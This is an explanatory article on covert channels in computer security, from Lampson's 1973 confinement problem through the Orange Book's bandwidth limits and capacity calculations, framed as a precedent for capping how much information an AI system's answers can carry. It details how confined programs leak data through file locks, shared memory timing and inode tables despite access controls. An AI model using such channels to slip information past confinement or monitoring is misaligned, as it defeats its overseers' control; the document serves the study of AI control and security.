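# Covert Channel Bandwidth Limits in Computer Security as a Precedent for Restricting AI Output

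## The confinement problem and the first covert channels

A covert channel is a path through a computer system that nobody meant for communication but that can carry information against the system's security policy. Computer scientists began studying these channels in the early 1970s, when organisations had started to run untrusted programs on secret data. Removing every channel proved impractical, so designers tried instead to limit how fast each one could leak information, and in the 1980s the US Department of Defense published limits in bits per second. Some AI safety researchers have since proposed a similar cap for AI, arguing that a question-answering system would be safer if its answers could carry only a little information. How far does experience in computer security support that proposal?

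### Lampson's customer, service and owner

The usual starting point is *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), a three-page paper from Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. Lampson considered a customer who runs a program, the service, that belongs to someone else, its owner. The customer has to give the service some confidential data, as a taxpayer might give income records to a program that calculates tax. Known protection methods could stop the service from reading anything else, but not from passing on the data it had been given. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller.

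A service that computes the wrong answer leaves evidence that the customer can use to claim compensation, but a leak usually leaves none. Jonathan Millen, who worked on covert channels at the MITRE Corporation, a US government research contractor, said in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that data theft can go unnoticed because the original data stay where they were.

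Lampson asked that no program be able to leak information, however it was written. He did not ask that every program keep working under confinement, and the system might well halt one that tried to escape.

Lampson listed seven possible leaks, numbered from 0 to 6. The first four use ordinary ways of storing and passing data. A service with memory can keep the data and hand them over when its owner next calls it (leak 0). A service can also write the data into a permanent file in its owner's directory (1), put them in a temporary file and give the owner access before the job ends (2), or send them as a message to another running program under the owner's control (3).

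The bill for the service (4) is a harder case because, like an AI's answer, somebody has to receive it. A service that can influence the amount can encode data in the digits. Lampson thought that a suitable restriction on the form of bills would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that getting to zero would take "more far-reaching measures". The service can also encode data in the amount of computing time it uses if the service's owner pays for the computing resources, but not if the customer does.

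Lampson credited the last two examples, a channel through file locks (5) and a channel through the load on the system (6), to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

### The file-lock channel

Many systems keep files consistent with an interlock that stops one program from writing a file while another is reading it. A program with no right to write anything can use this interlock to send data. It can hold a file open or leave it closed, and a second program can find out which by trying to open the same file.

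An open file stands for 1 and a closed file for 0. If the second program tries to open the file and fails, the value is 1. If it succeeds, the value is 0, and the program immediately closes the file to restore that value.

A single file would do if the two programs ran in step. They do not, because the operating system decides when each of them runs. A receiver that found the file open on two successive tests could not tell whether the sender meant 1 twice or had simply not moved on yet. Lampson's scheme therefore uses three files: *data* holds the bit, *sendclock* signals that a bit is ready, and *receiveclock* signals that the receiver has taken it. With both clock files closed at the start, one bit passes like this:

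1. The service sets *data* to the bit it wants to send and then opens *sendclock*.
2. The owner's program, which has been testing *sendclock*, finds it open. It tests *data*, records the bit and opens *receiveclock*.
3. The service finds *receiveclock* open and closes *sendclock*.
4. The owner's program finds *sendclock* closed and closes *receiveclock*.
5. The service finds *receiveclock* closed and can start on the next bit.

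The customer's data never appear in the contents of any file. The service needs only permission to read some files that its owner can write to. Twenty years later, the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) used the same pattern of one data variable and two synchronisation variables as a general picture of a covert channel. The center, the US body for evaluating secure computers, issued the guide for manufacturers and evaluators.

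Lampson had a remedy for this leak. When another program asks to write to a file that the service is reading, the system can make a copy for the service to keep reading, so the other program can write without detecting a reader. He wrote that the main difficulty was identifying all the kinds of storage an operating system provides, including those, like the lock, that people don't usually think of as storage.

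The load channel needs no files. The service varies its ratio of computing to input and output, or the rate at which it moves blocks of memory to and from disk, and a program running at the same time detects the resulting changes in the system's speed. Other users' work disturbs the signal. Lampson pointed out that information theory supplies encodings that will still get the message through, though perhaps at a very low rate, as long as the service has any effect on the system's speed.

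### Bits, entropy and capacity

Information theory measures the information in a message by the set of possible messages it was chosen from. Suppose the service can issue eight bills, and the owner considers them equally likely. Three yes-or-no answers can identify one of them, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the bill carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Entropy is the average information per message when messages may have different probabilities. For messages with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. With eight equally likely bills, the entropy is 3 bits, the maximum for eight possibilities. If one bill comes up half the time and the other seven are equally likely, the entropy falls to about 2.4 bits, because the owner can guess the bill correctly more often.

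Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably, in bits per second or bits per use. If the five steps of the file-lock exchange took 50 milliseconds, that channel would carry 20 bits per second. The bill has a capacity of 3 bits per use, so a hundred calls to the service could leak 300 bits. The security literature usually calls capacity "bandwidth", which in engineering means a range of frequencies.

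Noise lowers a covert channel's capacity but does not close the channel. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, gave the example of a channel that delivers a thousandth of a bit per second, where each bit has a 25 per cent chance of arriving wrong. A spy who wants the answer to one yes-or-no question gets a first indication after about seventeen minutes. If the sender keeps repeating the answer and the spy accepts whichever version arrives more often, the spy reaches 99 per cent confidence in around five hours.

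### Three classes of channel and four rules

Lampson sorted his examples of leaks into three classes. In a storage channel, the service can write to something the operating system maintains, and an unconfined program can read it. All his examples except the bill and the system load are storage channels. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. He used the term "covert channels" only for those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the service's effect on system load.

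In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999), Millen noted that the field had come to call both storage and timing channels "covert" and to treat legitimate channels as cases of information hiding. This wider sense of "covert channel" is now standard, but it still excludes legitimate channels such as the bill.

To block the leaks, Lampson first required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. He then stated a stricter rule, *total isolation*, under which the program calls no other program. This rule would be sufficient on its own, but he rejected it as impractical. As the file locks show, even an innocent request to the supervisor, the core of the operating system, can leak information. A program also makes implicit requests whenever it shares the processor or memory.

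Lampson's second rule, *transitivity*, lets a confined program call other programs, but the system must also confine any that the customer does not trust. Nothing can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it. A trustworthy supervisor has to block every channel, which requires its designers to find them all. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to do this in a system of even moderate complexity. For the sake of a plausibility argument, he assumed that his own examples covered the full range of channels.

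*Masking* requires that the caller, not the confined program, determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. This means customers set their own bills, and Lampson pointed out that industrial purchasing already works this way. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes what is due and sends an order for that sum, and the vendor may refuse the order. *Enforcement* requires the supervisor to make the program's behaviour match what the caller specified, for example by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity.

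Enforcement could require a lot of resources, so Lampson suggested that customers willing to accept some leakage could instead bound the capacity of the covert channels. This suggestion anticipated much of the later history. In the example of the eight bills, the service has no choice under masking because the customer fixes the bill, but under a 3-bit bound it can still use its 3 bits to leak whatever part of the secret it likes.

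Lampson offered the bound as an option for a customer who could tolerate some leakage, but he gave no figure for how much was tolerable. Later readers have drawn stronger advice from him. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026), which extends his setting from ordinary programs to AI agents that learn and act strategically, attributes to him the suggestion that designers who cannot remove a channel should reduce its capacity as far as utility permits.

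### Multilevel systems and Trojan horses

The US military had met the same problem before Lampson named it. Roger Schell, who led the Air Force's early work on secure operating systems, says in MIRI's *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* that people in his field called it the multilevel security problem. A multilevel system holds data of several classifications and serves users who lack clearance for some of it, so it must stop information from flowing from higher levels to lower ones. The alternatives, such as a separate computer for each level, were costly. In 1972, an expert panel estimated that such inefficiencies cost the Air Force $100 million a year, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997).

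The rule that nobody may read material above their clearance ("no read up") carries over from paper documents. It might be enough if only people were involved, since the military trusts a cleared officer not to copy secrets into an unclassified file. Programs need stricter rules because of the Trojan horse, a program that does its stated job while secretly working for someone else. Daniel Edwards of the National Security Agency introduced the term on the 1972 panel. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) illustrates it with a word processor whose author has added a hidden function that copies the user's files into the author's directory. When a user with Top Secret clearance runs the word processor, it inherits that user's permissions, so the ordinary controls allow the copying.

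David Bell and Leonard LaPadula at MITRE addressed this threat with a mathematical model that added a second rule, "no write down", which they called the *-property (pronounced "star property"). A program that can read Top Secret data may not write to anything at a lower level. The Trojan horse in the word processor can still read the secret file, but the system blocks it from writing the copy at a lower level.

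The file-lock channel breaks neither the rule on reading nor the rule on writing. In MacKenzie and Pottinger's multilevel version, a Top Secret program may read an unclassified file, because reading down is legal, and an uncleared program may write to the same file. Whenever the Top Secret program has the file open, the system rejects the uncleared program's attempts to write, so the Top Secret program can send a message through the pattern of rejections. The spy has an easier task than Lampson's owner because messages from low to high are legal. The receiver can acknowledge each bit openly and, as the National Computer Security Center noted, the channel needs no hidden variable for that purpose.

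Millen learned at a MITRE meeting that a system can be proved to obey its access rules and still leak information. The meeting concerned an experimental security kernel, a small core of code that enforces the access rules, for the PDP-11/45 computer. Millen had just finished a mathematical proof that the kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model. Its designer, Lee Schiller, then explained that a high-level process could signal to a lower-level one by using up their shared disk quota, because the lower-level process could detect that the space was gone. "How could this happen?" Millen recalled thinking. His proof covered access to the objects in the model, such as files, but the disk quota was not one of those objects.

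### Lipner's reply and the cost of hiding time

The file lock and the disk quota are storage channels, in which one program changes a stored state and another reads it. In a timing channel, one program changes how long something takes and another measures the delay. For example, on a machine where programs take short turns using the processor, the sender can use a small or large part of its turn, and the receiver reads a 0 or a 1 from how long it waits.

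Steven Lipner addressed this difference in 1975 in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*. According to Purdue University's lecture notes, *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, he argued that confinement and military security shared the goal of stopping information flow, and that the *-property could solve the problem for storage channels. This would require designers to identify every object in the system, which was difficult but possible.

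Lipner had also suggested a "high water mark" rule, which gives any new object the highest classification its creator has read. Jerome Saltzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology replied in an informal memo, *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), that the rule could itself open a channel. If programs at lower levels can detect that an object exists, a confined program can send them a 10-bit message by creating between 0 and 1,023 objects. The *-property seemed to avoid this by prohibiting programs from creating objects that lower levels could detect.

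To close timing channels, Lipner considered virtual time, in which each program sees a clock that depends only on its own activity. A program kept waiting for the processor would then see no gap in time. (A later technique, fuzzy time, makes the clock less precise instead.) Virtual time doesn't stop users from measuring time outside the system, since someone at a terminal can look at a wristwatch and notice that a reply came late. Lipner concluded that closing such channels seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Hook, *Confinement*, 2007), and he thought it might even be impossible where programs share physical resources.

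T. H. Van Vleck, who worked on Multics, an early operating system with a strong emphasis on security, thought until about 1976 that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. On the Multicians website, he recounts telling a colleague, Bob Mullen, that nobody could send a signal effectively that way. A few days later, Mullen showed him two processes in a terminal room. When someone typed into the first, the second typed out the same text a few seconds later.

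The sending process either read or did not read certain pages of a public library file. The receiving process then read the same pages and timed each read. A short delay meant that the page was already in main memory, and a long delay meant that the system had to fetch it from disk. Both processes did only what the rules allowed. On a large machine at MIT under average load, they transmitted text at about the speed of a teletype, with an occasional X in place of a letter when the simple code lost synchronization.

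Van Vleck concluded that any dynamically shared resource is a channel. The remedies he described would make the system less efficient, as Lipner had feared. The memory system would need extra bookkeeping and extra reads to close the page channel. Closing a similar channel through the processor would require the scheduler to reserve time for the higher levels in advance and leave the machine idle when they did not use it, which would lose much of the efficiency that had made sharing a computer attractive.

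Other builders of secure systems in the 1970s came to the same view. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that the team building a security kernel for IBM's widely used System/370 computers decided the best they could do in practice was reduce covert channels to "acceptable bandwidths". In the 1980s, the Department of Defense gave figures for what counted as acceptable.

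## The Orange Book's numerical limits on leakage

The Department of Defense published its numerical limits on leakage in the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, a set of rules for rating the security of computer systems. The document is known as the Orange Book because of its cover. The first edition came out in August 1983, and a slightly revised edition became a department-wide standard in December 1985.

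In the 1970s the Department of Defense paid contractors to develop secure computers. Late in that decade, as Lipner recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), it decided to let commercial manufacturers build the systems and have government experts rate them. The rules grew out of this change. Lipner, who had replied to Lampson in 1975, reviewed them before publication. The Department of Defense (1985) gave them three purposes: to give users a way to measure how far they could trust a system with sensitive data, to tell manufacturers what to build, and to give buyers security requirements for their specifications.

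In his memoir of helping to write the criteria, *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer counts covert channels among the reasons specialists stopped calling such systems "secure" and settled for "trusted".

### Classes B2, B3 and A1

Ratings ran from D, for systems that qualified for nothing higher, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Systems rated B1 or higher had to label data by classification and enforce rules like those of Bell and LaPadula, but the rules on covert channels began only at B2. Proctor and Neumann remarked that a B1 system would probably have many covert channels, all unrestricted. The C classes needed no rules on covert channels because a C system would always run at a single level, with no lower level to leak to.

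A developer seeking a B2 rating had to search thoroughly for storage channels and measure or estimate the maximum capacity of each one. The trusted computing base, the hardware and software that enforce the security policy, had to be able to audit the events that a program might use to exploit those channels. The developer also had to document the results of the search, the trade-offs of restricting the channels, and tests of any measures meant to slow them. If the audit mechanism could not detect the use of a known storage channel, the developer had to state that channel's capacity.

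At B3, the search covered all covert channels, including timing channels. The National Computer Security Center told developers to describe how a program could exploit each timing channel and to identify every component that could serve as an independent clock, since the receiver needs one to measure a delay. The audit requirement still applied only to storage channels.

A1 required the same security features as B3 but stronger evidence that the design was correct. Developers had to analyse covert channels with formal methods, which derive results mathematically from a precise specification of the system, though they could use informal methods to find timing channels. They also had to justify leaving any known channel in place. Proctor and Neumann noted that formal methods could find channels that informal ones missed, but tended to miss timing channels.

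Few products met these requirements. Lipner's table of evaluations completed from 1984 to 1998 has 76 entries, some for successive versions of the same product, and only 15 are at B2 or above. He attributes the shortage largely to weak demand.

### Three numbers and the reasons for them

The Orange Book's figures for acceptable leakage come from *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a short section in its second part. The class requirements contain none. The department observed in the guideline that slow channels are less of a threat than fast ones, but that slowing a channel often slows the system for legitimate users too. It wanted to give developers an idea of what counted as a "high" rate of leakage.

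The Orange Book classed a covert channel's bandwidth as high if it exceeded 100 bits per second, about the speed at which many computer terminals ran. The department thought it inappropriate to call a system "secure" if information could leak as fast as a common device normally produced output.

A covert channel below 1 bit per second was acceptable in most environments because every multilevel system had some slow channels deeply rooted in its design, and slowing them further could be very expensive.

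The lowest figure, 1 bit in 10 seconds, was the threshold for auditing. In some systems, developers could not bring every channel below 1 bit per second without hurting performance unacceptably, but they could record the use of these channels without slowing the system. The department therefore advised them to provide, wherever possible, the ability to audit any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second, so that administrators could detect a significant leak and respond through their own procedures.

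All three figures date from 1983. *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a list of the differences between the two editions, records no change to the guideline.

Even a slow channel can leak a lot of data if it stays open. The table below assumes a channel runs continuously at full capacity, with 8 bits to a character and 2,000 characters to a page.

| Capacity | Leakage per day | Time to leak one page | Status in the guideline |
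|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 8,640,000 bits (about 1.1 megabytes) | 2 minutes 40 seconds | High above this rate |
| 1 bit per second | 86,400 bits (about 10.8 kilobytes) | 4.4 hours | Acceptable in most environments below this rate |
| 0.1 bits per second | 8,640 bits (about 1.1 kilobytes) | 44 hours | Auditable, where possible, above this rate |

The guideline did not limit the total that a channel could leak or the number of channels in a system. A channel running at 1 bit per second would leak nearly 4 megabytes in a year. Twenty channels of 0.9 bits per second would each be acceptable, but a Trojan horse that could use them all at once would send 18 bits per second. The National Computer Security Center advised developers to consider such combinations, but noted that the Orange Book did not call for this.

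### Requirements and advice

The 1985 standard was mandatory for the department's own organisations when they evaluated systems for classified and other sensitive data. Its first part contains the criteria, which set out what a developer "shall" do to earn each rating. The guideline is in the second part, which uses "should" instead. To meet the B2 criteria, a developer had to look for storage channels and estimate their capacity. But no criterion disqualified a product for having a documented channel of 5 bits per second, or even 200.

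Specialists have differed on whether the figures were binding. Millen wrote in 1999 that there were "never any requirements, just guidelines", which kept expanding and changing. He was right about the figures, though developers did have to estimate channel capacities. Proctor and Neumann wrote in 1992, while the Orange Book was in force, that a B2 design "must avoid" storage channels faster than 1 bit per second.

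Manufacturers had reasons to treat the advice as a rule. The B2 clause on covert channels ends by referring developers to the guideline, and the government's evaluators had the final say on what the Orange Book meant. Lipner describes evaluators in the mid-1980s insisting on extensive design documents that manufacturers thought unnecessary for C2 and B1 products. None of his examples is a dispute over covert channels, but they suggest that ignoring a published figure would have been risky for a manufacturer.

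Evaluators rated a commercial product without considering any particular site. A separate official, the accreditor, decided whether a system could handle classified data in its actual setting, so a rating alone did not authorize that use.

### Eliminate, limit, audit or ignore

In its 1993 guide, the National Computer Security Center turned the guideline into a general policy with a lower limit, *b*, and an upper limit, *B*. The Orange Book's figures put these at 0.1 and 1 bit per second. The policy combines four ways of handling a channel:

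- **Eliminate** a channel above *B*, where possible, by changing the design. For example, a system can give each classification level its own section of memory.
- **Limit** a channel above *B* that has to stay, by adding noise or delays that bring it down to *B* where possible. Many systems number new processes in sequence, so a receiver can start two processes and tell from a gap in the numbers whether the sender started one in between. This channel can carry 10 to 500 bits per second, but assigning the numbers at random can reduce it to a negligible rate.
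- **Audit** storage channels above *b*, to discourage their use and help administrators detect leaks. The Orange Book required only the ability to audit these channels, and sites did not have to use it.
- **Ignore** channels below *b*.

The center's policy did not fully match the summary of the Orange Book's advice that it gave just beforehand, which was to eliminate channels above 0.1 bits per second wherever possible. A storage channel of 0.5 bits per second would be a candidate for removal under the summary but only for audit under the policy. Both let a rated system keep channels faster than 1 bit per second if removing or slowing them was impractical.

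The center conceded that the values 0.1 and 1 bit per second were "not justified based on any specific policy". Its only reasons for them were that handling covert channels could reduce performance, that 1 bit per second was acceptable in most environments, and that 100 bits per second was about the speed of old terminals or of a person typing. But the second reason only restates the 1 bit per second limit.

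The center also argued that choosing the right limits required analysing the threat in the place where the system would run. Besides a channel's speed, the considerations included how easy it is to exploit, how much capacity it loses to noise and delay under a normal load, whether it operates at too low a level of the system for practical audit, and how the data is classified. The center thought that channels of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable on a B2 system that holds only Secret and Top Secret data and cannot leak anything below Secret. The limits it suggested in two worked examples, one about satellite images and one about encryption keys, differ by a factor of five million.

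The center therefore treated *b* and *B* as outside the scope of the Orange Book and wanted accreditors to set them for each environment. But accreditors considered finished products, whose developers had already made the design choices that determined how fast the channels could transmit data. The center recommended adjustable delays, where practical, so that a site's security administrators could slow the channels.

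### The case for and against a fixed number

Even if every site should set its own limits, developers needed a published number as a target, because they had to decide how much delay to build in before they knew which sites would use the system. A common figure also gave buyers a reference point for comparing products. In a passage that Schaefer quotes from an earlier draft of the criteria, written in 1979, Grace Nibaldi of MITRE instead required that a system be able to audit storage channels, but gave no rate and left the seriousness of a leak to later analysis of the audit records.

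A numerical limit also discouraged developers from leaving the fastest channels in place. Proctor and Neumann criticised developers who left channels in place because they could not find a practical way to remove them, as if this meant a spy could not exploit them either. Under the guideline, a channel of 300 bits per second counted as high bandwidth no matter how hard it was to remove.

Millen complained about these numbers in 1999. The figure of 100 bits per second came from ASR-33 teletypes, which had become rare. Some hardware channels, such as those that arise when programs compete for a shared bus, could carry thousands of bits per second and were nearly unavoidable, so 100 no longer seemed high. Yet even 1 bit per second was too fast to protect a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in under nine minutes. The guideline was therefore too strict for the hardware, but raising the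 limits to suit faster machines would have left some of the most valuable secrets even less protected.

Proctor and Neumann thought that most sites should not tolerate covert channels at any speed. They suspected that the limit of 1 bit per second was simply a concession to the state of the art, since experts believed covert channels were inevitable at the time the department wrote the Orange Book. They doubted that many security officers worried about how quickly data leaked instead of whether it leaked.

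They did accept that a low rate could make a channel tolerable in special cases, such as tactical data that would no longer be secret by the time it leaked. Another case was data with a known price, if stealing it would cost a spy more than it was worth or preventing the leak would cost the owner too much. They called it foolish, and perhaps illegal, to put a price on national security secrets. For most other sites they wanted systems with no covert channels, which they thought practical if each processor handled only one security level and the levels shared only devices such as disks.

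In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) objected to relying on capacity alone, whatever limit is set on it. Capacity describes what a channel can do over a long transmission, so it is not a sufficient measure of security when the secret is short.

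## How a covert channel's capacity was calculated

Developers had to find a covert channel and estimate its capacity before they could compare it with the Orange Book's limits. The mathematics for estimating capacity was sound by the end of the 1980s, but methods for finding channels never became as reliable.

### Finding the channels

Analysts looked for a variable inside the trusted computing base that one program could change and another could detect, where the security policy prohibited the first from sending information to the second. In 1983 Richard Kemmerer proposed organising the search as a table, the shared resource matrix. Its rows are operations that programs can request, such as opening a file, and its columns are attributes of shared resources, such as the remaining disk space. The analyst enters an R where an operation reads an attribute and an M where the operation modifies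 it. For the disk quota that Schiller described, the column for remaining space would have an M beside writing a file and an R beside any operation that fails when the space runs out.

The analyst then marks the indirect reads. If an operation reads *x*, and the system sets *x* according to *y*, the operation also reads *y*. Any column with both an R and an M is a candidate channel. The analyst drops it if the two programs are allowed to communicate anyway, if the signal carries nothing useful, or if the sender and receiver are the same process. The analyst then has to work out how a program could send data through each remaining candidate, and some turn out to be unusable. For example, in Secure Xenix, a version of Unix that IBM built for a B2 rating, starting a new process raises a count in the table of open files, but no receiver can see that count.

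The matrix works with any description of a system, even an informal one. Millen remarked in 1999 that analysts could fill it in from a summary of commands, though he did not recommend this. The National Computer Security Center illustrated the problem with three variables in Secure Xenix. A matrix based on the reference manuals missed about half the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another, compared with an automated analysis of the source code.

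In information-flow analysis, analysts examine a specification or program one statement at a time. The statement "a := b" moves information from *b* to *a*. The statement "if v = k then w := b else w := c" also moves information from *v* to *w*, because anyone who sees *w* may learn whether *v* equals *k*. For each flow, the destination must have a classification at least as high as the source. Analysts usually gave these conditions to a theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, and treated a flow as a possible channel if the program could not prove its condition.

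This method catches every flow in the text under analysis, but it also raises many false alarms because the internal variables that carry covert channels often have no fixed classification. For SCOMP, a secure computer made by Honeywell, analysts were left with 68 unproved conditions, only 14 of which corresponded to covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 flows in a 20-line program, and 116 were false alarms.

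Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer took a different approach in 1982 with noninterference, which compares what a user sees with and without another user's activity. Let *w* be a sequence of inputs to the system that ends with one from a low-level user Y, and let *w*/X be the same sequence without any inputs from a high-level user X. X does not interfere with Y if, for every possible *w*,

Y(w) = Y(w/X)

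where Y(w) is the output that Y receives at the end. Y then sees exactly what it would have seen if X had done nothing. Nobody can check every possible sequence, but Goguen and Meseguer later proved that it is enough to check the effect of single inputs on the system's state. Even so, the center thought that doing this by hand might be impractical for a large system, and in 1993 no automated tools could handle one.

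None of these methods guaranteed a complete list, because they all examined a description of the system that left things out. Most analysts worked from formal specifications, and no formal method could show that the information flows in the code matched those in the specification. The work on SCOMP showed that a significant amount of code, including code for auditing, performance monitoring and debugging, had no counterpart in the specification. Any of this code might contain a variable that a spy could use. Guarantees that analysts had found every storage channel in the code were "questionable at best", according to the center.

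Analysing the source code itself could in principle reveal every storage channel except those in the hardware, but one such analysis of Secure Xenix took two programmer-years. Timing channels were even harder to find, and Kemmerer's matrix applied to them in principle but offered no specific help.

### Counting the possible messages

Capacity is easy to calculate if every symbol takes the same time to send. But symbols often take different times, and a sender can then send information faster by using the quicker ones more often. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed how to calculate capacity in this case for ordinary communication in 1948, and Millen adapted his solution to covert channels in 1989.

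The idea is to count messages. If N(t) different messages take exactly time *t* to send, then choosing one of them conveys log₂ N(t) bits. The capacity is the rate that this approaches as the messages get longer:

C = lim (log₂ N(t)) / t, as t → ∞

*An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) describes a simple timing channel. A processor takes jobs alternately from a high-level queue and a low-level one, and each job takes one unit of time. The receiver submits low-level jobs and times them. If the sender submits nothing, the receiver's job takes one unit, which stands for 0. If the sender also submits a job, the receiver waits two units, which stands for 1.

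Any message of length *t* therefore starts either with a 0, leaving *t* − 1 units for the rest, or with a 1, leaving *t* − 2. So the number of such messages is N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2), the rule that generates the Fibonacci numbers. Each Fibonacci number is about 1.618 times the one before it, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per unit of time. A sender who used 0 and 1 equally often would send only 0.67 bits per unit.

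In most storage channels, the time needed to send a bit also depends on the bit before it, because the sender may have to undo what it did last time. Millen therefore described a channel as a set of states, with a time for each transition between them. Two states are enough for most channels, because usually only the last bit sent affects how long the next one takes.

### An example from Secure Xenix

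Unix keeps a record called an inode for each file and holds the inodes of files in use in a table of limited size. Two programs can communicate through this table if the sender controls whether it is full. The receiver tries to open a file, which fails if the table is full. It records a 1 if the attempt fails, and otherwise records a 0 and closes the file.

The center calculated this channel's capacity using times measured on an IBM PS/2 Model 80. Opening a file took 12 milliseconds, whether or not the attempt succeeded, and closing one took 0.2 milliseconds. The processor took 3 milliseconds to switch from one program to the other, and each bit required two switches, so switching took 6 milliseconds per bit.

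| Table before | Bit | What the programs do | Table after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | Receiver fails to open a file | Full | 6 + 12 = 18 ms |
| Full | 0 | Sender closes a file; receiver opens one and closes it | Not full | 6 + 0.2 + 12 + 0.2 = 18.4 ms |
| Not full | 0 | Receiver opens a file and closes it | Not full | 6 + 12 + 0.2 = 18.2 ms |
| Not full | 1 | Sender opens a file; receiver fails to open one | Full | 6 + 12 + 12 = 30 ms |

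Let N₀(t) be the number of messages of duration *t* that start with the table full, and N₁(t) the number that start with a free place. Each message consists of a first bit and a shorter message, which gives two equations:

N₀(t) = N₀(t − 18) + N₁(t − 18.4)

N₁(t) = N₁(t − 18.2) + N₀(t − 30)

For long messages, both counts grow exponentially at the same rate, so N₀(t) is close to A₀xᵗ and N₁(t) to A₁xᵗ for some constants A₀ and A₁. Substituting these and dividing by xᵗ gives:

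A₀(1 − x^−18) = A₁ x^−18.4

A₁(1 − x^−18.2) = A₀ x^−30

Multiplying the two equations together removes the constants:

(1 − x^−18)(1 − x^−18.2) = x^−48.4

The largest solution is x ≈ 1.03356, at which both sides equal about 0.202. The printed guide has an extra zero in its value of x, but its final result is correct. Log₂ x is about 0.0476 bits per millisecond, so the capacity is about 47.6 bits per second. This is below the guideline's "high" rate but far above its acceptable rate.

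### A simpler formula

Tsai and Gligor (1988), in *A bandwidth computation model for covert storage channels and its applications*, had already published a formula that needs no equations to solve:

B = b / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs)

Here Ts is the average time the sender needs to set the variable, Tr is the average time the receiver needs to read it and prepare for the next bit, and Tcs is the time for one switch between programs. The factor *b* depends on the encoding and is usually 1. The averages assume that the four transitions are equally common. For the inode table, Ts is 3.05 milliseconds and Tr is 12.1 milliseconds. Including the time spent switching between programs, each bit takes 21.15 milliseconds on average, which gives a rate of 47.28 bits per second.

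The two results differ by less than 1 per cent because three of the four transitions take almost the same time. The center reported differences of up to 20 per cent for Secure Xenix channels in which a 0 and a 1 took similar times. It warned that the difference could be much larger if developers slowed a channel by delaying only the 0 or only the 1. Developers had good reason to do this because a delay on an error such as "table full" rarely affects legitimate programs.

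Suppose every failed attempt to open a file took two seconds longer. The average time per bit would rise to 1,021 milliseconds, and Tsai and Gligor's formula would give 0.98 bits per second, just under the guideline's limit of 1. Counting the messages gives about 2.5 bits per second, because the sender can use mostly quick 0s and convey information through the number of 0s between slow 1s.

For this reason, the center preferred Millen's method, and it interpreted the Orange Book's requirement for formal methods at A1 to mean this method or an equivalent.

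### Noise and other users

Both calculations assume that the receiver reads every bit correctly. When it may not, analysts have to work with mutual information, which is the amount that the receiver's observation Y reveals about the sender's symbol X. It equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the observation minus the uncertainty that remains once the symbol is known. The capacity of a noisy channel whose symbols take different times is

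C = max I(X;Y) / E(T)

where E(T) is the mean time per symbol. The maximum is over all the ways the sender could divide its use between the symbols. Moskowitz and colleagues took this formula from work by Verdú in 1990 and applied it to the processor channel. There, an innocent high-level program may submit a job just when the sender wants to send a 0. The receiver then waits two units and reads a 1. A 1 never turns into a 0.

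If *p* is the chance that a 0 arrives intact and *q* = 1 − *p*, they proved that the capacity is log₂ *w*, where *w* is the positive solution of

w^−t₂ + p q^(q/p) w^−t₁ = 1

and t₁ and t₂ are the times for the two observations. Without noise, this reduces to Shannon's result. With times of one and two units, corrupting a quarter of the 0s lowers the capacity from 0.69 to 0.34 bits per unit. Corrupting half of them still leaves 0.18.

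How much other users disturb a channel also depends on what the receiver knows about them. Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987) showed this with a machine that has two states and three users, where any user's input switches the state. One user is the sender, and another is the receiver, who can see only the current state. If the receiver knows what the third user did, each look at the state reveals whether the sender made an odd or an even number of inputs, which is one bit. The receiver learns nothing if the third user is equally likely to have made an odd or an even number of inputs and the receiver doesn't know which. In general, the capacity per look is 1 − H(*q*), where H is the binary entropy function and *q* is the chance that the inputs from everyone but the sender add up to an even number.

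This machine fails the noninterference test in every case, because removing the sender's inputs can change what the receiver sees. Millen called the test pessimistic because it implicitly allows for a spy who knows or controls what everyone else does. He also proved that no information flows when a machine passes the test, provided the sender's inputs are independent of other users' inputs.

### Which assumptions were cautious

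The center told analysts to leave out noise, other users and the time that the sender and receiver spend synchronising. All three omissions raise the estimate, which makes it cautious. Other programs could reduce a channel's capacity by up to about 75 per cent, according to an analysis by Tsai and Gligor. But the reduction depends on how busy the system is, and a spy could wait until few other programs are running. Synchronising also takes time, but an analyst can't predict a method that the two programs have agreed on privately.

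Using the fastest system calls was also cautious. In Unix, ten to forty calls could typically change or reveal a given channel variable, and the analyst had to base the estimate on the fastest ones a spy could use. The call that changes a file's size, for example, runs faster when it enlarges a file than when it shrinks one, but only shrinking frees disk space, so only the slower version can signal through the number of free blocks. To find the time needed to switch between programs, the center suggested measuring it perhaps a hundred thousand times and taking the minimum.

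Measuring on a single hardware configuration risked underestimating a channel's capacity. The result depends on the speed of the processor and disk, and also on the size of the memory, because a machine with little memory spends more time moving data to and from disk. If every step in the inode example took half as long, the capacity would double to about 95 bits per second. The center asked developers to state the configuration with each set of measurements, but an estimate for one machine could be far too low for its successor.

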